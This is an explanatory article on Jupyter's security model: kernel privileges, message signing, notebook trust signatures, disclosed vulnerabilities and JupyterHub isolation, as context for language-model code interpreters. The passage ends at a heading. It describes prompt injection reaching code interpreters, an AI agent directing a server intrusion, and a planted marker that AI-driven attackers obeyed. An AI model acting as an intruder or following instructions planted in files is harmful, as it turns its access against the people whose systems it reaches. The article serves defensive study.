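# The Jupyter trust model and code interpreters for language models

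## What can code in a Jupyter kernel do, and who can send it code?

Jupyter is an open-source project best known for the notebook, a document in which people write code in a web page, run it piece by piece and keep the results beside it. People use notebooks to explore data, set coursework and share analyses so that others can repeat them. A program called the kernel executes whatever code it receives, with all the rights of the user's account. Jupyter puts no limits on what that code may do, and its protections mostly concern who may send it.

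Language models now use a similar arrangement called a code interpreter, a tool that runs code the model writes and returns the result, often in a Python session that stays alive from one piece of code to the next. The code comes from the model instead of the person at the keyboard. Sometimes it comes indirectly from a stranger through prompt injection, which is text in material the model reads, such as a web page or spreadsheet, that the model takes as instructions. Jupyter's designers had a human user in mind, so how much of their design still works with a model depends on what they assumed about that user.

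### Notebook, server and kernel

A notebook file consists of cells. Siddik, Li and Bezemer (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook*, describe code cells, which hold source code, and Markdown cells, which hold formatted text, links and images. There are also raw cells, which the notebook leaves untouched for export to other formats. When a user runs a code cell, its output, such as text, a table, an error message or a chart, appears directly below it. The file stores code and output together, so someone who receives a notebook can see the results without running anything.

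Users can run cells in any order and as often as they like, and a number in brackets next to each cell shows where its latest run fell in the sequence. The order matters because variables stay in memory after the cell that created them has run. Suppose one cell loads a table, the next counts its columns and a third deletes a column. A user who runs all three and then reruns the second gets a different count. Siddik and colleagues cite research in which about 36% of notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub did not run in linear order. Reading a notebook from top to bottom therefore doesn't reliably show what the kernel has executed.

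The browser only displays the notebook. A web server called the notebook server opens notebook files, starts kernels and passes messages between kernel and browser. The kernel is a separate process that executes the code and keeps its variables in memory. (It is unrelated to the operating-system kernel.) Each kernel handles a particular language. Milligan (2018), in *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services*, found 104 kernels on the project's list, covering around 60 languages.

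Milligan notes that because the kernel is a separate process, a crash in the user's code does not crash the front end. This separation protects only against accidents. The server and kernel ordinarily run under the same account, so it does not keep code in the kernel away from the user's files. The server also offers a file browser and a terminal, so someone who can use the server can run programs on the machine without a kernel.

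### One cell, from the browser to the kernel and back

When a user runs a cell that contains `print(6 * 7)`, the page in the browser builds an `execute_request` message. Under Jupyter's message specification, the message has a header with a unique ID, a session ID, a username, a date and the message type. Its content holds the code as a plain string and a few switches, such as whether the code may ask the user for input and whether an error should cancel the requests waiting behind this one, but the message has no field for permissions.

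The browser sends this message over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either end can send at any time. The kernel does not use WebSockets. It listens on five sockets of ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and each socket has its own job:

| Socket | What it carries |
| --- | --- |
| Shell | Requests to run code or look up information, and the replies |
| IOPub | Everything the kernel broadcasts to all connected front ends: printed text, results, errors, status |
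| Stdin | The kernel's requests for typed input, and the user's answers |
| Control | Shutdown, restart and debugging messages, which should not wait behind a long computation |
| Heartbeat | Short signals that show the connection is still alive |

The server joins the two sides. It combines the kernel's sockets into the browser's single WebSocket, and, as Jupyter's *WebSocket kernel wire protocols* sets out, every WebSocket message therefore has to carry the name of its channel. The request to run `print(6 * 7)` carries the name "shell", and the server passes it on to the shell socket. Then the following happens:

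1. The kernel publishes the status "busy" on IOPub.
2. It also publishes the request itself there, so that any other front end connected to the same kernel can show what ran.
3. It runs the code. The `print` call writes 42 to the standard output, and the kernel broadcasts that text on IOPub.
4. It sends an `execute_reply` on the shell socket, with the status "ok" and the execution count that becomes the number beside the cell. Had the code failed, the reply would contain the name of the error and a traceback.
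5. It publishes the status "idle", which marks the end of the output for this request.

The server relays the kernel's messages to the browser. Each message includes a copy of the header of the request that caused it, and the page uses the ID in that copy to put 42 under the right cell. After sending "idle", the kernel keeps running with its variables in memory and waits for the next request.

Besides plain text, a cell can output HTML or JavaScript, which the browser may run as part of the page. If the output was saved in a file, whether the browser runs it depends on the notebook's signature, which is separate from any mechanism in the message path.

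### What the key on each message proves

ZeroMQ sockets are network ports, and other programs on the same computer can try to connect to them. The kernel needs some way to tell the server's messages from theirs. For this, Jupyter uses a connection file, a small file that holds the kernel's address, its port numbers and a secret key. The server and the kernel both have the file. (In a newer variant the kernel picks its own ports and reports them to the server in a signed message.)

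With the key, the sender computes an HMAC for every message. The letters stand for hash-based message authentication code. A hash function, here SHA-256 by default, turns input of any length into a short digest, and changing a single character of the input yields a completely different digest. An HMAC mixes a secret key into the computation, so that only someone who has the key can produce the right digest for a given message. In Jupyter's case, with $k$ for the key and $\|$ for joining pieces of data end to end,

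$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(k,\ \text{header} \,\|\, \text{parent header} \,\|\, \text{metadata} \,\|\, \text{content}).$$

The parent header is a copy of the header from the message being answered, and it is empty for a new request. The kernel recomputes the digest with its own copy of the key. If the result matches the digest sent with the message, the sender had the key and nobody altered the four signed parts in transit.

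A matching HMAC digest does not show that code is safe to run. A request to delete the user's home folder can have a valid digest, just like a request to print 42, because the computation doesn't depend on what the code would do. The username in the header is whatever the sender put there, and the digest doesn't cover binary data attached to a message. HMAC also doesn't encrypt messages, so other users on a shared machine may still be able to listen in.

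The check is also optional. According to Jupyter's specification, an empty key in the connection file turns it off, and any program that can reach the kernel's ports can then run code in the kernel.

The WebSocket messages between browser and server have no place for an HMAC, so the server adds the digest when it forwards a request to the kernel. For an ordinary notebook, a valid digest therefore means that the server forwarded the request, and the server signs code from anyone who has logged in. The HMAC keeps other programs from bypassing the server, but it doesn't protect the kernel from someone who gets through a weak login.

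It also does not separate the same user's kernels from one another. Code in one kernel runs under an account that can read another kernel's connection file, including the key. This is hardly a breach by Jupyter's standards, because the code could already do anything the account could.

### What "the user's privileges" covers

The notebook server, in Milligan's description, makes no attempt to gain or drop permissions relative to the person who started it. The kernel inherits the same rights. On a typical personal laptop, one line of Python in a cell can therefore:

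- read, change or delete the user's own files, whether or not they have anything to do with the notebook;
- read the private SSH keys in the user's home folder, which log their owner in to other computers (a passphrase on the key helps, if there is one);
- read cloud credentials from a settings file or an environment variable, and use them to open storage or rent servers in the owner's name;
- connect to other devices on the local network, such as a router's settings page or a database that only accepts connections from inside the building.

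None of this requires a special technique, because Python opens a private key the same way it opens a data file, just with a different path. The operating system will still refuse access to other people's files and to anything that needs administrator rights, unless the user is an administrator with those rights switched on.

The developers left the kernel unrestricted on purpose. "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution," they write in Jupyter's security documentation, adding that limits would make notebooks less useful. That argument is fair for an analyst, who needs to read files, install packages, query databases and send jobs to other machines, and couldn't work in a kernel that blocked these. The analyst could also do all of this from a terminal, so restricting the kernel would do little to protect the account.

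But the argument depends on the sender owning the account and meaning to run the code. The documentation bases trust on one question, "Did the current user do this?" Once a user chooses to run something, the developers count it as trusted, even if the user neither wrote nor read it. Running all the cells of a colleague's notebook therefore counts as approving every line. People do this constantly, usually without harm, but the design leaves them to judge whether the code is safe.

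Anyone who wants a tighter limit has to put it around the Jupyter kernel. Milligan mentions file permissions and containers. A container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of files, other processes and the network, but shares the operating-system kernel with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine goes further because it is a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel. A Jupyter kernel inside either one still runs any code it receives, but that code may have less to find. For example, a line of Python that looks for SSH keys will find none if nobody has put any inside.

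### The login token

Nothing limits what the code can do, and the server signs whatever it forwards, so security depends heavily on who can reach the server. An unmodified notebook server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, which Milligan describes as an assumption that the user is local. Since version 4.3 of the notebook software, the server has also required a token by default.

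The token is a long random string that the server generates when it starts and prints in the terminal as part of a web address. The user can paste that address into a browser or type the token into a login form, and a program can send the token in a request header. If the server opens the browser itself, it uses an extra token, which it discards after the browser's first request. From then on, the browser identifies itself with a cookie, a small piece of data that it stores and sends with each request. If the user sets a password, the server stores a hash of it and no longer generates a token by default.

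A token is useful even on a server that accepts only local connections, because other people may have accounts on the machine. The user's own browser can also be a risk, because it has pages from many sites open alongside the notebook. Browsers use a page's origin, the combination of its scheme, host and port, to decide which other pages may read its data. A notebook at `http://localhost:8888` has a different origin from a news site, so a script on the news site normally cannot read the notebook.

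Cross-site scripting gets around that separation by making a site serve an attacker's script, which then acts with the visitor's rights on that site. On a discussion forum, the script might post messages in the visitor's name. On a notebook server, the visitor's rights include running code, so the script can send an `execute_request` just as the real page does. An attacker can therefore use a flaw in how a web page displays text to take control of the user's account on the computer. The token doesn't prevent this, because the browser has already logged in.

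Users can turn off authentication by setting both the token and password to empty strings. Jupyter's documentation advises against this unless some other layer controls access. If the server also accepts connections from the internet, anyone who finds its address can use the notebooks, file browser and terminal with the permissions of the account running the server.

Aqua Security, a container and cloud security company, once searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 10,000 Jupyter notebooks that anyone could reach. Most required a login, but 70 did not, and those gave full control over the host. The count is old and 70 is a small share, though it leaves out servers with passwords that an attacker could guess. An attacker could find the 70 open servers with the same search.

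### What attackers did with exposed servers

Cado Security's *Qubitstrike* (October 2023) describes a campaign against exposed Jupyter servers and follows one intrusion on Cado's honeypot, a machine set up to attract attackers and stocked with bait credentials. Somebody connected from an address in Tunis, opened a terminal through Jupyter and entered a handful of commands over 195 seconds, a pace that led the researchers to conclude that a person was typing. The last command started the Qubitstrike malware.

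The malware's targets match the list of the user's privileges fairly closely. It searched the disk for credential files, including those for Amazon's cloud service AWS and for Google Cloud, and sent what it found to the attackers. It tried to spread over SSH to machines that the host had a record of connecting to. It also used the processor to mine cryptocurrency. Cado Security got an alert that someone had opened the bait AWS file, and shortly afterwards a second alert that the attacker was trying the credentials. The attempts then stopped, probably because the attacker had recognised the bait. A honeypot can show what intruders try to do with a server, but not how many real servers they got into.

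Similar campaigns followed. Gould (2025), in *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer*, reported one that affected both Windows and Linux. A few months later, Aqua Security's *AI-Generated Malware in Panda Image Hides Persistent Linux Threat* described Koske, another cryptomining program, which the company thought a language model had probably helped to write. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers got in through "misconfigured" installations of JupyterLab, the newer notebook interface. A user of Jupyter's forum asked in the thread *Koske malware* what the owners had misconfigured. Someone, apparently the original article's author, replied that the servers were on the internet with no authentication, and that they had also seen passwords like 123456.

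The owners of those servers had left them open, but a flaw in Marimo, a different notebook system for Python, exposed careful users too. Marimo's server checked logins, but the WebSocket endpoint for its terminal skipped the check, so anyone who connected there got a shell with the rights of the Marimo process. The cloud security company Sysdig saw an attacker exploit the flaw within ten hours of its disclosure in April 2026. Sysdig's *AI agent at the wheel* (2026), published the following month, describes an intrusion through Marimo in which an AI agent chose the steps after the break-in as it went along.

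In September 2026 Sysdig described another intruder using the same flaw, this time a human with no sign of help from a language model. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) reports that the intruder opened a new connection to the notebook at 18:57:22 and four seconds later had an AWS key stored by the application. At 18:57:30 the intruder logged in to a bastion host, the guarded entrance to a private network, with an SSH key just fetched from the AWS account.

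*Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that before those eight seconds, the intruder had spent about four hours writing and debugging the scripts, and had stored them on the machine so that a single command would run the whole chain. The full session lasted nine hours and included more than 850 commands. Sysdig presented the case as proof that skilled people can move at machine speed, which is true in the sense that a finished script runs at the same speed whoever wrote it. Once an attacker has finished preparing, someone defending a notebook server may have no time to react.

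Sysdig had planted a defensive prompt injection in the container that held the notebook, with instructions for any language model that read a certain file to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker that the company had profiled exploiting this flaw repeated the marker. The human attacker looked at the file twice and did not repeat it.

The container did not limit how far this intruder got. Neither account of the case mentions an escape from it, and the intruder did not need one, because the container already held credentials for the cloud account and had an outbound network connection. Mascellino reports that Sysdig advises owners to install the corrected version and put the terminal behind a login or disable it. Sysdig also advises them to narrow the permissions on the notebook's cloud credentials, so that an intruder who obtains them cannot use them to fetch the key to the bastion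 host.

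## What does a notebook's signature vouch for?

The attackers in those campaigns connected to the notebook server themselves. A notebook file is another way in, because the user who opens it has already logged in. If code in the file could run when it was opened, the file's author would need neither a token nor a password.

Saved outputs can create this danger because an interactive chart or a formatted table may contain JavaScript that the browser would run as part of the Jupyter page. Code cells don't, since they do nothing until the user runs them. fecon236's *Security of Jupyter notebooks* (2018), from the documentation of a toolkit for financial economics, quotes Thomas Kluyver, one of Jupyter's core developers. Kluyver writes that users can look at a code cell before running it and decide whether it seems reasonable, but JavaScript in an output is invisible on the page, and "it can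 talk to the kernel and send it Python code".

The developers therefore set a narrow goal. In Jupyter's security documentation, they ask only that no code should run merely because a user opened somebody else's notebook. IPython, the project out of which Jupyter grew, introduced a scheme for this in version 2.0, and the rules have stayed the same since:

- Outputs that the current user produced may run HTML and JavaScript.
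- In all other outputs, Jupyter sanitises the HTML, which means removing the parts that could run code, and never runs the JavaScript.
- In Markdown cells, Jupyter always sanitises the HTML, even if the user trusts the notebook.

Jupyter's trust rules are based on the question "Did the current user do this?" While the notebook is open, Jupyter treats every output from the current session as the user's own, including the output of code that a language model wrote. The notebook's signature keeps a record of the answer after the user closes the notebook.

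### How Jupyter signs a notebook

Each user has a secret key for signing notebooks. In IPython's source code, the program draws 1,024 random bytes and writes them to a file that only the user may read. With this key, $k$, the server computes an HMAC of the notebook. It is the same kind of keyed digest that protects messages to the kernel, but with a different key and for a different purpose:

$$s = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(k,\ \text{entire notebook}).$$

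"Entire" means the code, the Markdown text, the outputs and the notebook's metadata, so adding a comma to a heading changes the digest. The server stores the digest in a database that only the user can write to. On Linux, this is the file `~/.local/share/jupyter/nbsignatures.db`.

The server updates trust at three moments:

1. **Opening.** The server computes the digest of the file and looks for it in the database. If it finds a match, the browser runs the saved HTML and JavaScript. Otherwise the notebook is untrusted. Plain text and ordinary pictures still appear, but an interactive chart does not.
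2. **Running a cell.** The cell's new output is trusted, even if the rest of the notebook is not.
3. **Saving.** The server checks whether any untrusted output remains. If none does, it signs the new version. If even one remains, it stores no signature, and the next time the user opens the file everything in it is untrusted, including charts that the user made.

IPython 2 kept the signature in the notebook file. As IPython's documentation from that time explains, the server computed a digest with the user's key and compared it with the one in the file. An attacker could write anything into the signature field, but couldn't compute the right digest without the key.

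For IPython 3, Min RK moved the signatures into a database and deleted the signature line from 29 notebooks in the project's own repository (*Merge pull request #7244 from minrk/rm-signature*). The key matters less in this design because an attacker who wants a new notebook to open as trusted must add an entry to the database, and anyone who can write to the database already has the user's privileges.

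The database also lets a user withdraw trust from a single notebook. Under the old design, a copy that contained a valid signature stayed trusted until the user replaced the key, which made every other notebook untrusted too. Now Jupyter can delete one entry, which makes every copy of that version untrusted.

Each entry in the signature database represents one exact version of a notebook, regardless of where the file is stored. If a user restores last week's version from a backup, it opens as trusted. Kluyver notes that a fresh download also opens as trusted if the user has previously trusted an identical notebook. Min RK limited the database to 65,535 entries, which take up about 12 megabytes. When the database exceeds the limit, Jupyter deletes the least recently used quarter of the entries. In one of Min RK's tests, with a limit of eight, adding a ninth signature deleted the three oldest.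 An old notebook can therefore become untrusted even if nobody has changed it. If the database software is missing, the server treats every notebook as untrusted, which is less convenient for the user but does not reduce protection.

### A harmful cell in a trusted notebook

Suppose a colleague sends a notebook with three cells. The first loads a table of sales, and the second draws an interactive chart. The third looks like a cleanup step but deletes the home folder of whoever runs it. The colleague ran only the first two before saving.

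The notebook's digest is not in the recipient's database, so the notebook opens as untrusted. The recipient sees the text of the table and a gap where the chart should be, and no code has run. The recipient then uses the menu to clear all outputs and saves the file. No untrusted output remains, so the server signs the notebook, and it opens as trusted the next time.

The third cell is exactly as the colleague wrote it. Jupyter has never examined it, and the cell will delete the home folder if the recipient runs all the cells. The digest covers that cell, so the notebook would open as untrusted if somebody changed the cell outside the user's own sessions. But a matching digest only lets saved outputs run. In the file format documentation, Jupyter's developers describe trusted notebooks as those that "may show dynamic output as soon as they're loaded".

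The word "trusted" could easily mislead someone who sees it next to a page of code. A notebook signature also differs from a publisher's signature on a software release. fecon236's documentation calls the notebooks of a related project secure if they come from its GitHub repository, because the project signs its releases and anyone can check the signature with GitHub. A signed release identifies its publisher, though the publisher may still have made a mistake or meant harm. A notebook signature doesn't identify anyone, and other people can't check it because they would need the user's secret key.

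The scheme also stops protecting the user once harmful code has run. A kernel runs with the user's permissions, so code in a cell can read the secret key, write to the database and mark any other notebook as trusted.

### Trusting a notebook by hand

A recipient who can't rerun a notebook, because data or software is missing or the computation takes days, can choose "Trust Notebook" from the File menu or run the command `jupyter trust` on the file. Both compute a signature for the notebook as it stands and add it to the database, without checking the contents for anything harmful. Unlike clearing the outputs, this keeps any script the sender put in them, and the browser may now run it.

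This matters most to people who work together, because each of them has a different key and every notebook they exchange arrives untrusted. The IPython 2 documentation warned that the same thing happened to one person with two computers. Jupyter's developers suggest three ways for collaborators to deal with this. They can rerun each notebook when they receive it, which isn't always possible. They can trust each one by hand, which the developers call "annoying, but easy". Or they can share a signature database.

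In IPython 2, collaborators had to share the secret key. Jupyter now has a setting that lets them choose the directory for the signature database, but they still need the same key as well as the same database, because different keys give different digests for the same notebook. A team would probably put a shared database on a network drive. According to the older documentation for the notebook server, however, SQLite, the database software that Jupyter uses, works badly on NFS, a common system for sharing files over a network. Jupyter's developers were still looking for a better solution at the time.

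Sharing the database also weakens the rule, because Jupyter can then check only whether somebody in the group produced an output, not whether the current user did. If one member trusts a notebook without looking at it, its scripts can run for any other member who opens it. Working separately has a different risk, because people whose charts keep disappearing have a good reason to click "Trust Notebook" without first looking at the contents.

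The trust model also limits how authors can change a notebook's appearance. Before IPython 2.0, many did this by putting hidden JavaScript or style instructions in Markdown cells, which the sanitiser now removes. The developers commented that "security is always at odds with convenience" and accepted the inconvenience with regret.

### Why one script is enough

Protection against an untrusted notebook depends on the sanitiser. If a script gets past it, the script runs in the notebook's origin (cross-site scripting) and can use the user's login to send code to a kernel. If no kernel is running, the script can start one or open a terminal.

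Since version 2.0, Jupyter Server, the current form of the notebook server, has let its owner give users different permissions to read, write or execute. This does little to stop such a script. The restrictions are off by default, and when on, they apply to the logged-in user, so the script can do whatever that user can. Jupyter's developers also advise treating permission to use a kernel as equal to all the other permissions. Someone who may only "execute" can run a line of Python that reads or changes the same files.

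### When opening a notebook ran code

In August 2021, the developers disclosed two flaws that defeated the scheme's main purpose. According to Jupyter's announcement, a malicious notebook could run an attacker's code as soon as a user viewed it, in all recent versions of JupyterLab and the older Notebook interface. The flaws are listed as CVE-2021-32797 and CVE-2021-32798 in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws.

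CVE-2021-32798 affected the Notebook interface, which sanitised HTML with an outdated version of Google Caja that its makers no longer maintained. According to the entry *CVE-2021-32798* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a way around Caja was already public.

JupyterLab also cleaned most of the HTML in an untrusted notebook but overlooked the form attribute that normally sets where a form's contents are sent. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-32797* (2021), an attacker could use that attribute to run code when the user opened the notebook. *CVE-2021-32797* from Wiz, a cloud security company, credits Guillaume Jeanne of Google with the discovery and lists every version of JupyterLab up to then as affected.

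EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, rated the risk from both flaws as "up to critical" in *Advisory-SVG-CVE-2021-32798* (2021), which it sent to its sites. The advisory offered no workaround, so sites had to update. In both cases, the signature check could correctly treat the notebook as untrusted, but the sanitiser then let through code that could run.

CVE-2024-43805 showed that an attacker doesn't always need to put a script in the notebook. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2536* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes the technique as DOM clobbering. Browsers let a page's scripts look up some HTML elements by name. If an attacker adds an element with the right name, one of Jupyter's own scripts may read that element instead of the intended value. The sanitiser had let these names through.

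A user only had to open a notebook with malicious Markdown cells, or preview a malicious Markdown file, to be exposed. The attacker could then read whatever the user could read and send requests in the user's name. People who could not update immediately could switch off the parts of JupyterLab that display mathematics and Markdown previews. According to OSV's entry, some Markdown may display differently with the corrected sanitiser, but a setting restores the old behaviour.

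### The flaws of 2026

Researchers and developers disclosed several more flaws in 2026. Most of these needed the user to do something besides opening a notebook.

CVE-2026-40171 is a JupyterLab flaw that an attacker could exploit with one click from the user. JupyterLab's command linker lets an author put a link or button in Markdown text that triggers one of the interface's own commands. In *CVE-2026-40171* (2026), MITRE, which maintains the CVE catalogue, traces the flaw to the command for showing help. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2682* (2026) explains that an attacker could make the element look exactly like a legitimate control. If the user clicked it, the attacker could steal the user's login token and use it to read and change files, run code in kernels and open terminals.

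The developers had assumed that an untrusted notebook could safely offer buttons for Jupyter's own commands. Asking "Did the current user do this?" is misleading here, because the user did click, but the notebook's author had decided what the click would do. Daniel Teixeira of NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, reported the flaw. The new versions correct it and let administrators turn off command links entirely. Anyone who could not update could disable the help extension.

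The signature check protects the page where people normally read notebooks, but Jupyter Server has another page that converts a notebook into a different format, such as an ordinary web page, and can show the result in the browser. In CVE-2026-44727, the conversion tool did not sanitise outputs by default, and the server displayed the result in Jupyter's own origin. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-366* (2026), a script in a saved output could then read the login cookie, use the server's entire interface and run code in a kernel. The victim had to be logged in and visit the conversion page for the attacker's notebook. The flaw affected every version before the fix.

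To fix this, the server now sends an instruction with the converted page that tells the browser to treat the page as though it came from a separate origin. Scripts on the page can still run, so charts can stay interactive, but they can't read Jupyter's cookies or act with the user's login. This is a stronger defence than better sanitising would be, because it works even against HTML tricks that nobody has anticipated.

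CVE-2026-73415 involved no notebook, so there was no signature to check. It concerned SVG, an image format that describes shapes in text and can also contain scripts. JupyterLab's image viewer gave each image a temporary address in the browser. According to NVD (2026), the viewer cancelled that address too early, and a specially made image could keep Jupyter's origin. If the user opened the image in the viewer and then in a new browser tab, the browser handled it as a document instead of a picture, and its script could run code on the server.

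MITRE's *CVE-2026-73415* (2026) rates the attack as complex. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation on the day the record appeared, but judged that a successful attack would give the attacker total control.

The same releases of JupyterLab fixed a flaw in settings files, which users can exchange to share their display preferences. OSV's *CVE-2026-73417* (2026) reports that JupyterLab inserted two page margin settings into the page without checking that they contained only margins, so an attacker could put code there. The victim usually had to import the file, but JupyterLab applied it automatically if the attacker could write to a shared settings folder.

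The table lists each flaw's severity and the versions that fix it. The severity numbers are Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores, which run from 0 to 10. For the 2021 flaws, the table shows EGI's rating.

| Flaw | What the user had to do | Severity | Corrected versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2021-32797 | Open a notebook | Up to critical | JupyterLab 1.2.21, 2.2.10, 2.3.2, 3.0.17 and 3.1.4 |
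| CVE-2021-32798 | Open a notebook | Up to critical | Notebook 5.7.11 and 6.4.1 |
| CVE-2024-43805 | Open a notebook or preview a Markdown file | 7.6 (CVSS 3.1) or 8.8 (CVSS 4.0) | JupyterLab 3.6.8 and 4.2.5, Notebook 7.2.2 |
| CVE-2026-40171 | Open a notebook and click once | 8.4 | JupyterLab 4.5.7, Notebook 7.5.6 |
| CVE-2026-44727 | Visit the conversion page for a notebook | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0) or 5.4 (CVSS 3.1) | Jupyter Server 2.20.0 |
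| CVE-2026-73415 | Open an image, then open it in a new tab | 7.5 | JupyterLab 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 |
| CVE-2026-73417 | Import a settings file, or use a shared installation where an attacker has placed one | 8.6 | JupyterLab 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 |

### Why CVE-2026-44727 has scores of 9.3 and 5.4

*CVE-2026-44727* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists two severity scores for the same vulnerability, 9.3 (critical) and 5.4 (medium). An administrator might install the fix overnight or leave it for a month, depending on which score they see. The scores use different versions of CVSS, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

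*ALT-PU-2026-10135-1*, an update notice from the Linux distribution ALT Linux, includes the individual ratings behind each score. In both sets of ratings, the attacker works over a network, already has a low level of access and needs the victim to do something. The damage ratings differ. The 9.3 score is based on high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that the attacker can read the data, change it and stop the system from working. The 5.4 score is based on low harm to the first two and no effect on availability.

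A short calculation shows how much this matters. For a flaw whose effects spread beyond the vulnerable component, as the 5.4 rating assumes, CVSS 3.1 uses the formula

$$\text{score} = 1.08 \times (\text{impact} + \text{exploitability}),$$

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. The exploitability of this flaw comes to 2.27. The lower damage ratings give an impact of 2.73, and so a score of 5.4. If all three damage ratings are high and everything else stays the same, the impact rises to 6.05 and the score to 9.0. Nearly the whole gap therefore comes from the judgement about damage. Endor Labs, a software security company, lists a third score of 8.2, also under CVSS 3.1. That one assumes high damage but an attacker who works locally instead of over a network.

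In Jupyter, the script can copy or delete all of the user's files, so 9.3 reflects the possible damage much better than the lower ratings, which would suit cross-site scripting on an ordinary website. It is also the score in the original CVE record, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44727* (2026) lists as issued by GitHub.

Debian's tracking page for the flaw, *CVE-2026-44727*, nevertheless calls it a "minor issue", and Debian postponed the fix for two of its older releases. That rating could be reasonable if it refers to the likelihood of an attack, since the attacker has to get a logged-in user to visit one particular page, but it would be hard to defend if it refers to the consequences of a successful one.

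### How common are these flaws?

Security advisories show that these attacks are possible, but they give little evidence of how often people receive a harmful notebook. Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, studied 8,647 notebooks from GitHub and 1,038 from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. They found no security issues in the notebooks themselves.

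This is only weak evidence that a stranger's notebook is safe to open. The researchers began with the 1,000 Jupyter projects with the most stars on GitHub and kept 376 that were active and involved real development. They were mainly looking for ordinary programming mistakes, and examined 230 of them by hand. Someone who writes a notebook to attack its readers probably won't publish it in a popular project and then submit corrections to it.

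The researchers also examined the software that runs notebooks. They collected 40,962 changes from 156 repositories belonging to JupyterHub, Jupyter Server and JupyterLab. A keyword search of developers' descriptions of the changes left 400 candidates. The researchers then had a language model match these to a standard list of dangerous weaknesses and checked the results by hand, which left 62 changes related to security.

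Nineteen of these concerned failed protection mechanisms, and 14 of them involved cross-site request forgery, in which a page on another site gets the visitor's browser to send a request to a server where the visitor is logged in. Another 17 changes concerned access control. Only four fell into the class that includes cross-site scripting, so flaws like the ones in the table account for a small share of the security work. That share may be misleading, because the count gives a one-line precaution the same weight as a flaw that lets any notebook take over an account, and the keyword search would have missed a fix with a vague description.

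Jiang and colleagues also collected 60 CVE reports from 2015 to 2024. Most of those rated high or critical involved web security or access control. The number of reports mentioning Jupyter notebooks doubled between 2023 and 2024, which could mean more flaws, more people looking for them, or both.

Some of the changes made Jupyter less strict. In one, a developer suppressed warnings about unencrypted connections on single-user servers, because encryption is hard to set up and the warnings annoyed people working alone. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to Jupyter's history as a program for one person on one computer. They warn that the same relaxed settings can let attackers in when an organisation puts the server on a public network.

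## How do shared JupyterHub deployments keep users apart?

JupyterHub lets a group, such as a university class or a research laboratory, use Jupyter on shared machines. Each person logs in through a web page and gets their own notebook server. Because a kernel runs any code it receives, every user can run programs on these machines, and the administrator has to stop those programs from reaching other people's work.

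Shared JupyterHub deployments need to separate both users' processes and their web pages. Separating processes keeps code in Alice's kernel from reading Bob's files. Separating web pages keeps a page from Alice's server from using Bob's login when it opens in Bob's browser. Either separation can fail on its own. If Alice and Bob have separate computers behind one web address, a script on Alice's page may still run code on Bob's computer. If they have separate web addresses but share a badly configured machine, Alice can open a terminal and read Bob's files.

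### From the login page to a running server

In JupyterHub's *Technical Overview*, the developers divide the software into a hub, a proxy and single-user servers. The hub manages accounts and logins. The proxy receives all traffic from outside and passes it to the right place, and no other part listens on a public address. Each single-user server is a notebook server for one person. When Alice logs in at `https://hub.example.org`, this happens:

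1. The proxy forwards her request to the hub, which sits at the path `/hub`.
2. The hub gives her login details to an authenticator, a component that checks them against the machine's own accounts or an outside service such as GitHub. The authenticator returns her username.
3. A component called the spawner starts a single-user server for that username.
4. The hub tells the proxy to send every request under `/user/alice` to the new server.
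5. The hub stores a login cookie in her browser and redirects her to `/user/alice`. Her server has no cookie for her yet, so it sends the browser back to the hub to confirm who she is, and then sets its own.

From then on the hub does little. JupyterHub's *A conceptual overview* describes the single-user server as a normal Jupyter server that reports to the hub when it starts. An administrator can set up the proxy so that people can keep working while the hub is down. Since kernels normally inherit the server's permissions, the spawner determines what a user's code can access by choosing where the server runs and under which account.

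JupyterHub's *Security Overview* says the software is designed for "modestly sized groups" of semi-trusted users, and that its default configuration is not suitable for untrusted ones. Min RK, who maintains JupyterHub, explains what semi-trusted means in a forum thread, *Interpreting the Security Docs*. He writes that an attack through another user's browser takes effort, malice and trickery, so the default may be acceptable where enforcing the rules afterwards is enough. That works for a university, which knows its students and can discipline them, but not for a public service that anyone can join with a throwaway email address.

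Trusting users is not enough, because a well-meaning student might run a stranger's harmful notebook, and disciplining the student would not deter whoever wrote it.

### Separate accounts on one machine

JupyterHub's default spawner starts each server on the hub's machine, under the user's ordinary Unix account. This is much the same as letting everyone log in over SSH and start Jupyter themselves. The hub has to run as root, the Unix administrator account, because only root can start processes under other people's accounts. An attacker who takes over the hub therefore controls the whole machine. SudoSpawner lets the hub run without root, but the administrator must still permit it to start processes as other users.

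The Littlest JupyterHub is a ready-made installation for a single machine. According to its *Security Considerations*, it creates a Unix account for each person the first time they start a notebook server, with `jupyter-` in front of the username. Without that prefix, somebody who registered as "root" would get the administrator's account. It also closes each home folder to people outside the folder's group.

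The Littlest JupyterHub gives each user a private, temporary `/tmp` folder. Programs on a Unix machine normally share `/tmp` for temporary files, and the project's developers call this sharing a consistent source of security problems. A program may leave private data there or pick up a file that another user has planted.

Unlike other users, the hub's administrators can become root on the server without entering a password. Anyone who guesses an administrator's password can therefore read and change everybody's work. The author of a harmful notebook can do the same if an administrator runs it, because code in a kernel can request root rights just as a person at a terminal can.

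Deleting a user in JupyterHub leaves the Unix account in place, so the person may still have access. A former administrator could also have added another way in before being removed. The developers describe the software as a beta version and advise against using it where security is critical.

### Containers and Kubernetes pods

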